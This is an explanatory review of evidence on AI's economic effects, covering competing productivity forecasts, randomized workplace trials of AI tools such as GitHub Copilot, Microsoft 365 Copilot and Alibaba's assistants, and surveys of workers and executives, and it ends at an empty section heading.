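*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds adaptation after early adoption and stresses the wide gap between models and useful products. A model's high test score does not show that a product built on it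 will help anyone.

AI spreads most slowly in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its use in such fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations, institutions and regulators change slowly. Before a hospital lets AI decide on treatment, for example, it has to establish how often the system is wrong, who is liable for harm and which staff will check its decisions. A better model helps with the first problem but does little for the other two.

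The argument resembles the J-curve, since both depend on slow reorganisation, but the J-curve assumes that firms have already started. If firms are spending heavily on new processes, official figures understate productivity and a rise should follow. If most have only given staff a chatbot, there is little unmeasured investment and no reason to expect a rise soon.

Amodei replies that companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that if old firms are slow, start-ups will help them or replace them. He thinks slow diffusion only delays AI's effects. His point about start-ups is a good one for industries that are easy to enter, but a new hospital or bank faces the same regulators as an old one. His point about fast adoption is weaker, because a company can buy AI for all its staff without changing how it works.

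Software is the best early test, because AI is most advanced there. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that coding agents have not replaced the people who use them. This is evidence against the idea that jobs disappear as soon as AI can do much of the work. It is much weaker evidence that AI won't replace software engineers in the future, since the agents are still improving.

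Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that their view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that builds better AI, and that even then no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He still expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect dramatic institutional change. They claim that change will be slow, but slow change could eventually bring large productivity gains, or replace workers for small ones. Narayanan shares some of Acemoglu's worry that AI will replace workers for small gains. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI research gives too much attention to automating work and too little to helping people do it.

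### Where the four positions part

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) say that forecasts diverge because they depend on several things that are hard to predict, including how fast AI improves and spreads. Their chart of the debate puts Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient" and Amodei among "the alarmed". The four positions differ on at least five questions of fact.

1. How much work will firms give to AI? Acemoglu expects it to be profitable in about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years, and Aghion and Bunel in 30%. Amodei expects AI to be capable of most or all jobs in much less than five years. Narayanan and Kapoor think capability is a poor guide to use.
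2. How much does AI save where firms use it? Acemoglu's figure is 14% of the cost of a task, and Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply about 23%. Amodei's growth forecast needs far larger savings.
3. How far have firms got with reorganising? The J-curve forecast requires them to be investing heavily already, while Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the change is still to come.
4. Will people keep an essential part of each job? Amodei expects AI to close the remaining gaps quickly, and the others expect people to stay necessary for much longer.
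5. Will enough new work appear for the people AI displaces? Aghion and Bunel are optimistic. Acemoglu doubts it unless the industry changes direction, and Amodei fears that AI will do the new work as well.

The next table lists each position's predictions for the next few years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no forecast for jobs or wages, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures, so several entries in their rows are inferences from their arguments.

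| Position | Output | Jobs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for small gains (Acemoglu) | TFP growth rises by less than 0.1 points a year | Losses in the occupations where firms automate; few new tasks | Average pay rises by under 1% in ten years; some groups lose |
| Large but delayed gains (Brynjolfsson and colleagues; Aghion and Bunel) | Measured productivity is flat or dips, then grows by roughly 0.7–1.3 points a year more than before | Staff move to new tasks as firms reorganise; no large fall overall | Little change at first, then growth with productivity |
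| Large gains and displacement (Amodei) | Growth could reach 10% a year or more | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20%, by 2030 | Very low for many displaced workers |
| Slow change (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No visible break from the trend | The content of jobs changes before their number does | No visible break from the trend |

Only Amodei's forecast would be easy to recognise in national statistics within two or three years. An extra 0.06 points of TFP growth a year is too small to detect, a J-curve can lower measured growth before raising it, and slow change would barely alter the figures. To tell these three apart, economists have to study how much AI lowers the cost of a task within firms and what employers do with the time it saves.

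## What randomized trials at work have found

The best evidence on how much time AI saves inside firms comes from randomized trials, which assign workers or tasks by chance to get help from AI. Since 2022, researchers have run such trials with office workers, customer-service staff and programmers. Most trials found that AI saved time or raised output, though usually by less than laboratory experiments had suggested, and one found that AI slowed people down.

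### Why chance should decide who gets AI

Workers who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. They may be more enthusiastic or more junior, or have work that suits the technology, and any of these could affect their output with or without AI. Random assignment deals with this problem because, with enough people, workers who are offered the tool and workers who aren't will be alike on average in everything else.

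Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, show how far off a non-random comparison can be. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. They made one estimate by difference-in-differences, comparing the change in output among programmers who took up Copilot with the change among those who had not, and another using only the differences in use created by random assignment. At Microsoft, difference-in-differences gave 8% more completed tasks and the randomized estimate was 27%. At Accenture the figures were 53% and 18%. The randomized estimates are imprecise, so some of these gaps may be noise. But the gaps go in opposite directions, which means readers can't correct a non-random study by assuming that such studies are always too optimistic.

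The 14% gain in customer service that Acemoglu uses comes from a study that was not randomized, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It found that less skilled staff at a call centre gained most from an AI assistant. The employer introduced the assistant in stages, so the study compared staff who already had it with staff who were still waiting. The 14% may well be right, but this comparison, unlike a randomized trial, assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. That would be false if, for example, managers gave the assistant first to teams that were already getting better.

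Workers in a randomized trial decide for themselves whether to use the tool they are offered, so researchers report two numbers. The effect of access is the average difference between everyone who was offered the tool, whether or not they used it, and everyone who wasn't. The effect of use is the effect on those who used the tool because they were offered it.

The second number comes from dividing the first by the difference in use. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI in Action* for an AI assistant at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Giving customer-service staff the assistant raised the share of chats in which they used its suggestions by about 25 percentage points and cut the time they took to identify a customer's problem by 8%. If that quarter of chats produced the whole saving, the saving in those chats must have been about four times as large. The exact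 calculation, in logarithms, gives 28%.

The division assumes that access helps only through use. Its result applies only to people who used the tool because they were offered it, and they may gain more or less than those who turned it down. A manager deciding whether to buy licences would want to know the effect of access, but the effect of use is a better guide to what happens once a tool has become routine.

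### Office workers

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. This product, which is separate from GitHub Copilot, adds AI to Microsoft's programs for email, documents and video meetings. The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024 and included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. About half of the workers got access for six months. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covers 56 firms and just over 6,000 workers.

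Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours (95% interval 0.9 to 1.7). Among workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many email conversations as before, did less email outside working hours, and gained nearly four hours a week of uninterrupted time in blocks of at least half an hour.

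The 3.6-hour figure is probably too high because the calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users, who were only about a third of those with access. More than 90% used Copilot at least once, and the occasional users presumably saved some time too. Counting everyone who used the tool in the second half of the trial, about 80% of those with access, gives a saving of two hours a week.

Workers used Copilot most in video meetings, which it can transcribe and summarise, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. This may be because a worker can't shorten a meeting unless her colleagues agree, whereas she can change how she deals with her inbox on her own. Better notes could also have made meetings more useful, so that people moved more of their work into them, but this explanation fits less well with the finding that the kinds of meeting people attended hardly changed. The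 number of documents people completed did not change measurably, though there were signs that they finished documents faster, especially those they wrote with colleagues.

Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers with access used it in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use much better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Differences in training and management may explain this, though Dillon and colleagues could not observe either.

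The data came from usage logs from Microsoft's programs, which record hours accurately but don't measure the quality of the work. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The company reviewed the paper for privacy, and the researchers had full discretion over the results.

### Customer-service staff

Alibaba's trial of its AI assistant lasted four weeks in January and February 2024 and involved 5,940 staff, all with less than a year in the job. About half had access to the assistant, which was built on Alibaba's Qwen language models and suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Staff could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Those with access used suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of them never used any.

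At Alibaba, access to an AI assistant made customer service chats 1.1% shorter and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The estimated effects of using it were about four times as large, at 4.1% and 0.18 points. But 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change that share. Ni and colleagues think this is because company rules fix which refunds, exchanges and repairs staff may offer. The assistant helped staff reach the permitted answer sooner and communicate it better, but it didn't give them a better answer to offer.

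The effects varied widely with staff members' earlier ratings. Ratings rose by 0.81 points in the lowest-rated fifth of staff. In the top fifth they fell by 0.28 points, and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. Top staff who used the assistant also took longer to reply and spent more time away from each chat while they dealt with other customers. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served them well. They rule out several other explanations, such as harder cases or worse suggestions for the top group.

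The difference in ratings looks suspiciously large, however. Some people in the lowest group had probably just had a bad month, so their ratings should have risen a little even without AI. Comparing staff with and without the assistant inside each group would cancel out this rise. But ratings in the lowest group with the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the assistant's estimated effect. Both figures can be right only if similar staff without the assistant hardly improved. Some of the gain at the bottom, and some of the loss at the top, may therefore be ordinary drift towards the average. This objection applies less to the slower replies, because Ni and colleagues did not sort people by reply speed.

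*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial at Alibaba that tested something closer to replacing workers. An AI agent talked to customers and carried out the work itself, while a member of staff supervised it and took over when necessary. The trial ran for 17 days in August 2024 with 647 staff. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial. Alibaba considered only about 6% of these chats standard enough for the AI.

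Chats became 3.2% shorter on average, with no significant change in overall ratings or repeat contacts. Chats eligible for the AI became 17% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. Ratings rose by 0.09 points in the remaining chats, which staff handled themselves. Staff switched away from those customers less often, presumably because the AI had taken over some of the staff's other work.

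To find out where the AI went wrong, Wang and colleagues compared each AI-started chat with a similar one that a person handled throughout. This comparison is not randomized, and the chats that the AI finished by itself were probably easier than the rest.

- The AI finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without help. They were 65% shorter than chats with a person and customers came back no more often, but ratings were 0.86 points lower.
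- In 44% of chats, monitoring software called in a person because the problem was beyond the AI. These chats took 19% longer than if a person had handled them from the start, with no loss of quality.
- In 9% of chats, the software called in a person because the customer was frustrated. These took 41% longer, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and repeat contacts rose by 6 percentage points.
- In the other 12%, staff stepped in on their own initiative. They lost less time than when the software called them in, and ratings fell by 0.52 points.

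Staff who took over a chat with a frustrated customer wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought they couldn't turn the chat around. The trial can't show whether Alibaba saved money, because the company paid staff for each chat in this category even if the AI had dealt with it. Chat length is also a poor measure of labour, since staff handle about three chats at a time. The AI handled a small share of chats and often needed staff to step in, which fits the idea that AI replaces workers with only small productivity gains, but this was an early system that Alibaba had first developed only three months before.

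### Programmers

The three trials of GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023 covered 4,867 programmers. Those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues counted a task as a pull request, a proposed change that other programmers review before adding it to the shared code. Less experienced programmers adopted the tool more often and gained more from it.

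The interval is wide partly because programmers' output is irregular. At Microsoft, people submitted a pull request in only 37% of the weeks observed. Few people took up the tool at first, and 30–40% of programmers at the three firms never tried it. The effect on pull requests was statistically distinguishable from zero only at Microsoft, which ended its trial early because programmers in the comparison group wanted Copilot too. Accenture abandoned a further trial after it laid off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it reduces the combined gain to 21%.

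The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved about 10% more of the code they looked at, but at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%.

Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, because a programmer can split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues reply that each company has its own conventions about the size of a pull request, and that these conventions change slowly. That defence is reasonable for a tool that completes lines of code, but weaker for newer tools that can write a whole pull request by themselves.

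METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

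The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Before they started, they had expected a 24% cut. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read a description of the trial predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them therefore deserve a good deal of caution, even when the workers are experts and have just done the work.

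The slowdown finding is now out of date. Becker and colleagues tested early-2025 tools with programmers who knew their code extremely well, in large projects with strict standards, and warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with the latest tools, including agents that write and test code on their own. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

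METR (2026) published the results in February. Returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR reports these figures as "a speedup of -18%" and -4%, which are easy to misread as slowdowns because the negative sign means less time. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because many programmers are no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

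Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts six of them to 57 minutes and the other four to 15 minutes. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 33% of the time. If the programmer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. The trial will also underestimate the saving if the programmers who gain most from AI refuse to take part.

This argument assumes that programmers know roughly where AI helps them, which the 2025 trial gives us reason to doubt. If people avoid working without AI only because they enjoy using it, leaving them out may bias the estimate very little. But programmers are unlikely to mistake two hours for 20, so the largest savings are probably real. METR also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have been discouraged by the pay rather than by anything to do with AI.

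It was less clear which way other problems biased the results. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Some were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR concluded that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". It is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks.

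### How large the savings are

The table summarizes the results. For the trials by Dillon, Cui and Ni and their colleagues, the 95% intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

| Study | Participants | AI tool and period | What chance decided | Main results (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers at 66 firms | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Who got a licence | Email time: 1.3 hours a week less from access (0.9 to 1.7), 3.6 less from regular use (2.7 to 4.4). Meetings: no change |
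| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers at 3 firms | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Who got access, or got it first | Completed tasks: 26% more from use (6% to 46%) |
| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 customer-service staff | Assistant built on Qwen, early 2024 | Who got access | Chat length: 1.1% less from access (0.1% to 2.1%), 4.1% less from use (0.3% to 7.8%). Repeat contacts: no change |
| Wang and colleagues | 647 customer-service staff | Supervised AI agent, August 2024 | Who worked with the agent | Chat length: 3.2% less (p < 0.001). Ratings of chats the AI could take: 0.41 points lower (p < 0.001) |
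| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7, early 2025 | Which tasks allowed AI | Time per task: 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, returning programmers | 10 programmers | Latest tools, from August 2025 | Which tasks allowed AI | Time per task: 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, new programmers | 47 programmers | Latest tools, from August 2025 | Which tasks allowed AI | Time per task: 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
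| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Support staff at one call centre | Assistant built on a GPT model | Nothing (staggered rollout) | Productivity: 14% more |

These savings are mostly smaller than those in laboratory experiments. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Laboratory researchers choose a task that suits AI and tell people to use it, whereas workers have to find out for themselves where it helps, and much of what they do depends on other people.

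The time savings in the workplace trials were roughly similar to the 27% labour saving in Acemoglu's forecast, or smaller. Completing 26% more tasks in a week means spending about 21% less time on each. Regular users of Microsoft 365 Copilot spent 31% less time on email, and Alibaba's staff shortened chats by about 4%. The saving over a whole job is smaller still, since 1.3 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week.

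The trials therefore give no strong reason to think that Acemoglu's 27% was too low for the AI of 2022 to 2024. They are much weaker evidence about current AI, because most of them tested tools that suggested text or code for a person to accept, and METR's latest trial, which included agents, probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain. The trials also don't show how many of the economy's tasks firms will give to AI.

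### Effects outside the trials

Employers kept on both the workers with AI and those without it for comparison, so the trials can't show whether employers would later need fewer people. If AI lets each of 100 support staff handle 14% more customers, the firm could serve 14% more customers with the same staff or the same number of customers with 88 people, and the trial results would be the same either way.

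Both groups in a trial work for the same firm, with the same prices and competitors, so comparing them can't detect the productivity effect, which depends on lower prices and higher sales. The comparison also can't distinguish a gain for the economy from business that one firm has taken from another. Even within the firm, a trial overstates the gain if workers with AI take over work from colleagues without it, and understates the gain if they teach those colleagues what they have learned.

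Gains that require reorganisation are the hardest to measure in a trial. Microsoft let each firm in its trial buy only 300 licences, and the typical worker with Copilot had just one close colleague who also had it. Such teams could not redesign their meetings around AI, so the lack of change in meetings is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone had the tool. The trials were also short. Alibaba gave all staff its assistant the day after a four-week trial and its AI agent the day after a 17-day trial, which left no comparison group for measuring slower effects, including the years-long changes in the J-curve forecast. Some researchers have randomized whole businesses and measured their revenue. This allows owners to reorganise, but any added revenue may have come from rivals' customers.

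## Whether time saved becomes output

The workplace trials found that AI saves people time on particular tasks, but saved time adds to output only if someone uses it to produce more. A worker who finishes early may instead take a longer break or wait for a colleague to do the next step. Economists have looked for the extra output in surveys of workers, software projects, company revenue and national statistics. They have found much less than the time savings would suggest, and it is still hard to see in the national figures.

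### The most that saved time could add

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate the saving in the United States every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, using a representative online survey. They ask people who used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else counts as saving nothing. By this measure, AI saved 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

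In mid-2026, people used AI in 6.3 of every 100 hours worked, and the same work would have taken about 2.2 more hours without it. If all the saved time went into equally valuable work, labour productivity would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. That would be the total gain since the tools appeared. The saving grew by 0.8 points in 18 months, so the yearly gain would be about half a percentage point.

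Bick and colleagues themselves convert time saved into output more cautiously. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) estimates that users save 5.4% of their hours and, by applying a standard model of production to the survey data, that the gain for the whole workforce is 1.1%. Applying the same ratio to the latest saving gives a gain of about 1.7%.

Even a 2.2% saving in labour is large next to Acemoglu's forecast. Labour makes up very roughly 60% of costs, so this would cut total costs by about 1.3%, twice the gain in total factor productivity he expects over ten years. Either workers overstate the saving, or most of it isn't turning into output, or his forecast is too low.

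People may overstate the time AI saves them, as METR's programmers did when they believed AI had sped them up but it had slowed them down. However, the reported saving per hour of use is close to the 27% that Acemoglu took from experiments. In mid-2026, 6.3 hours with AI did the work of about 8.5 hours without it, a saving of 26%, the same as in late 2024. The total time saved grew because people used AI for more of their work, while the saving per hour stayed flat even though the models improved a great deal in those 18 months. The survey may miss some improvement among the heaviest users, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours.

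AI use has plenty of room to grow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which uses the same survey, found that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

### Time that stays with the worker

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. For each of their main tasks, workers separately reported how AI had changed the hours they spent on it and how much they now produced if their output before AI was 100. Those who had used AI in the past week reported spending 3.8% less time working, or 1.4% across the whole workforce. Time saved and change in output had almost no correlation (0.008).

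Suh and Oh also found that, after controlling for occupation, industry, age and education, each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with no change in output, with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 0.3%. Output would have risen by about 1% if workers had put all the saved time into more of the same work. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly kept the time for themselves. Users spent 1.3 percentage points more of their time at work on breaks and idle time, and people who saved more time were happier with their jobs.

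The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the survey measured time. Someone who uses AI to write twice as many reports in the same hours has doubled her output but saved no time by this measure. Someone who writes the same number of reports in half the time has saved time without raising output. A workforce of both would show no positive correlation, even if AI had raised average output a good deal. Errors in people's answers would also push the correlation towards zero, and there were probably many errors, since 36% of users said their output had fallen. The rise in idle time is better support for Suh and Oh's conclusion.

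The Bank of Korea repeated the exercise on a larger scale in August and September 2026, surveying 16,342 people, and AI users reported saving 9.2% of their working time (Lee, 2026, *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive*). Many of them said they spent that time on core tasks or extra work (IANS, 2026, *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited*). But the Bank again found no clear link between the time people saved and increases in the amount or quality of their work. The reported saving had more than doubled in a year, which makes it harder to argue that the savings were too small to show up in output.

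How saved time affects productivity in national statistics depends on what the employer does. If a clerk finishes her work by three o'clock but stays at her desk until five, her paid hours and output are the same as before, so measured productivity doesn't change. If she goes home at three and the employer pays her for fewer hours, output per hour rises. In the first case the clerk benefits from an easier day, but the employer gains only if managers notice the spare time and fill it with useful work.

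### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to trace time savings through several stages of production, because programmers record their work as they go. They write lines of code, save sets of changes as "commits", submit pull requests for colleagues to review, and eventually publish a release, a packaged version for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared each programmer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active programmer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using an earlier comparison group avoids the problem that many programmers who now seem not to use AI do use it privately.

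They studied three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, some agents write code alongside the programmer, and others finish a task by themselves. The table shows how much each stage grew 21 to 30 weeks after people started using each kind, and the last column adds the three together.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three |
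|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work, since AI tends to write more of them than a person would for the same purpose. But the gains also shrink between commits and releases, where the length of the code matters less. Programmers may start using a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate all the gains. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by making the same comparison for people who had adopted products without AI, and found much smaller effects.

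Their explanation is that each stage needs both human work and the previous stage's output. People have to decide which features to build, review the code, test it and judge when it is ready for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two inputs, which means that one is hard to substitute for the other. If the elasticity were zero, a stage would need them in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame.

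Their estimates amount to a simple rule if the amount of human work stays the same. Let G be the multiple by which one stage has grown. The next stage grows by a multiple of

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

With autocomplete, lines of code grew to 3.28 times their earlier level. Applying the rule at each later stage gives gains of about 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The fit is good, but a rule with two adjustable numbers can fit five data points fairly easily. Under this rule, if AI could write unlimited code for free and did nothing else, files would grow by at most 59% and releases by about 9%.

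Agents raised releases by more than that because they also help with the later stages. Given how much code agents added, the rule predicts much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than programmers achieved. The limit set by human work should therefore loosen as AI takes on more of the reviewing and testing.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of final output, because one with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. Fewer, larger releases could therefore hide some of the gain. Demirer and colleagues looked instead at whether people were using more software. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and mildly in Google's Play Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen, and a growing share have hardly any users. Many may be bad, or people may not have found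 them yet.

These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. They also don't cover all of 2026, since the paper dates from May. Later counts of activity have the same limitations. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that programmers were sending much more code to GitHub than a year earlier, and publishing more software packages, but couldn't establish how much usable software resulted.

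### A company that doubled its pull requests

Code review is the most visible of these bottlenecks. If a team's programmers write ten changes a week and its reviewers can check ten, writing code faster won't increase output until the team reviews faster, finds more reviewers or checks less carefully. Testing is also a bottleneck when changes have to wait for a shared test system or for customers to try them.

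*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of the tools. Active programmers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

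It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences estimate to compare people with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. The gain was about 12% when people started using the tools and grew with use, reaching 46% by April 2026. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automatic code review, so the true effect could be anywhere between 46% and 109%.

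The 46% estimate assumes that more AI use caused more output, but productive programmers may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18% for the effect of adoption itself, and the 18% was not statistically significant. Those methods probably understate a gain that grows over time. However, this company was close to the best possible setting, and the gain was small and uncertain in its older code.

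The company got more work out of its programmers. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so programmers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, though some of the bugs they fixed may have come from AI-written code.

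But the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company kept up mostly by having people check less.

- People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the rise and 68% afterwards, while AI tools went from reviewing about 19% to about 84%.
- The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
- Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval, compared with others of similar size by the same programmer.

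The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more likely. Slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands, would not show up in this measure.

Using AI for code review as well does not necessarily solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that nearly all of the programmers it surveyed had used AI in reviews, but those who did still had trouble with the volume of code to review, probably because teams with too much to review turn to AI for help. Only 13–23% let AI write review comments by itself, and most used it to understand the code they were reviewing.

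The tools were cheap compared with programmers' salaries. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, reached $856 per programmer a month in April 2026, or about $61 for each extra pull request if AI caused the 46% gain. If the extra pull requests are worth having, the saving is much larger than in "so-so" automation. But the study had no revenue data, so it could not show whether customers paid for any of the extra work.

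### What executives report

Executives can see whether time savings have reached their firm's sales, and most report no effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. In the March revision of the paper, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, while the February version put the share at "over 80%". *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 89% for productivity and an average gain of 0.29%.

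A New Zealand government survey of nearly 10,000 businesses had more positive results. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026), almost 60% of firms using AI reported higher worker productivity, and nearly 90% reported no change in employment. These results are more recent than the four-country figure, which also covers firms that don't use AI. An executive can also believe that staff have become more productive without being able to point to a gain in sales.

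Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured that last difference by asking nearly 750 US financial executives how much AI had raised output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives the productivity gain that the executives' answers imply.

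| Average effect of AI on output per worker | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| What executives reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| What their revenue and employment figures imply | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind productivity, and note that the gain executives reported for 2025 matches the one implied by their forecasts for 2026. That could be right, but executives who believe AI has already made their staff more productive will expect sales to follow. Some of the gap between reported gains and revenue could also last. If competition forces firms to pass their savings on in lower prices, revenue understates the gain. If staff keep the saved time for themselves, as in Korea, it won't add revenue.

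The executives rated cutting labour costs lower than making production more efficient as a reason for investing in AI. The firms with the largest implied gains tended to want AI for new products or for reaching customers. This is evidence against the idea that firms mainly buy AI to replace people, though executives may prefer not to give that reason in a survey. Additional capital, such as equipment, explained only about 15% of the implied gain.

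### How cutting staff raises output per worker

Baslandze and colleagues' subtraction also shows why output per worker can rise when output doesn't, as when a shop replaces a cashier with a machine that costs about as much. If a firm cuts 5% of its staff and its sales stay the same, its sales per worker rise by 5.3%.

Executives in the four-country survey predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. So about half of the expected productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. The share is similar for US executives, who expect productivity to rise by 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. They plan to make most of the reduction by hiring less. US employees instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. These forecasts don't show whether the cuts have begun, and they are not evidence that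 AI will make the economy much richer.

The effect on a whole country depends on what happens to the people who leave their jobs. If they find equally productive work, national output rises by what they produce there. If they stay unemployed, output stays the same but output per hour goes up, because the country worked fewer hours. National productivity can also rise if the people who lose their jobs produced less than average, even if nobody else produces any more. Looking at total output alongside output per hour is therefore safer.

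### Trials and causal studies of firms

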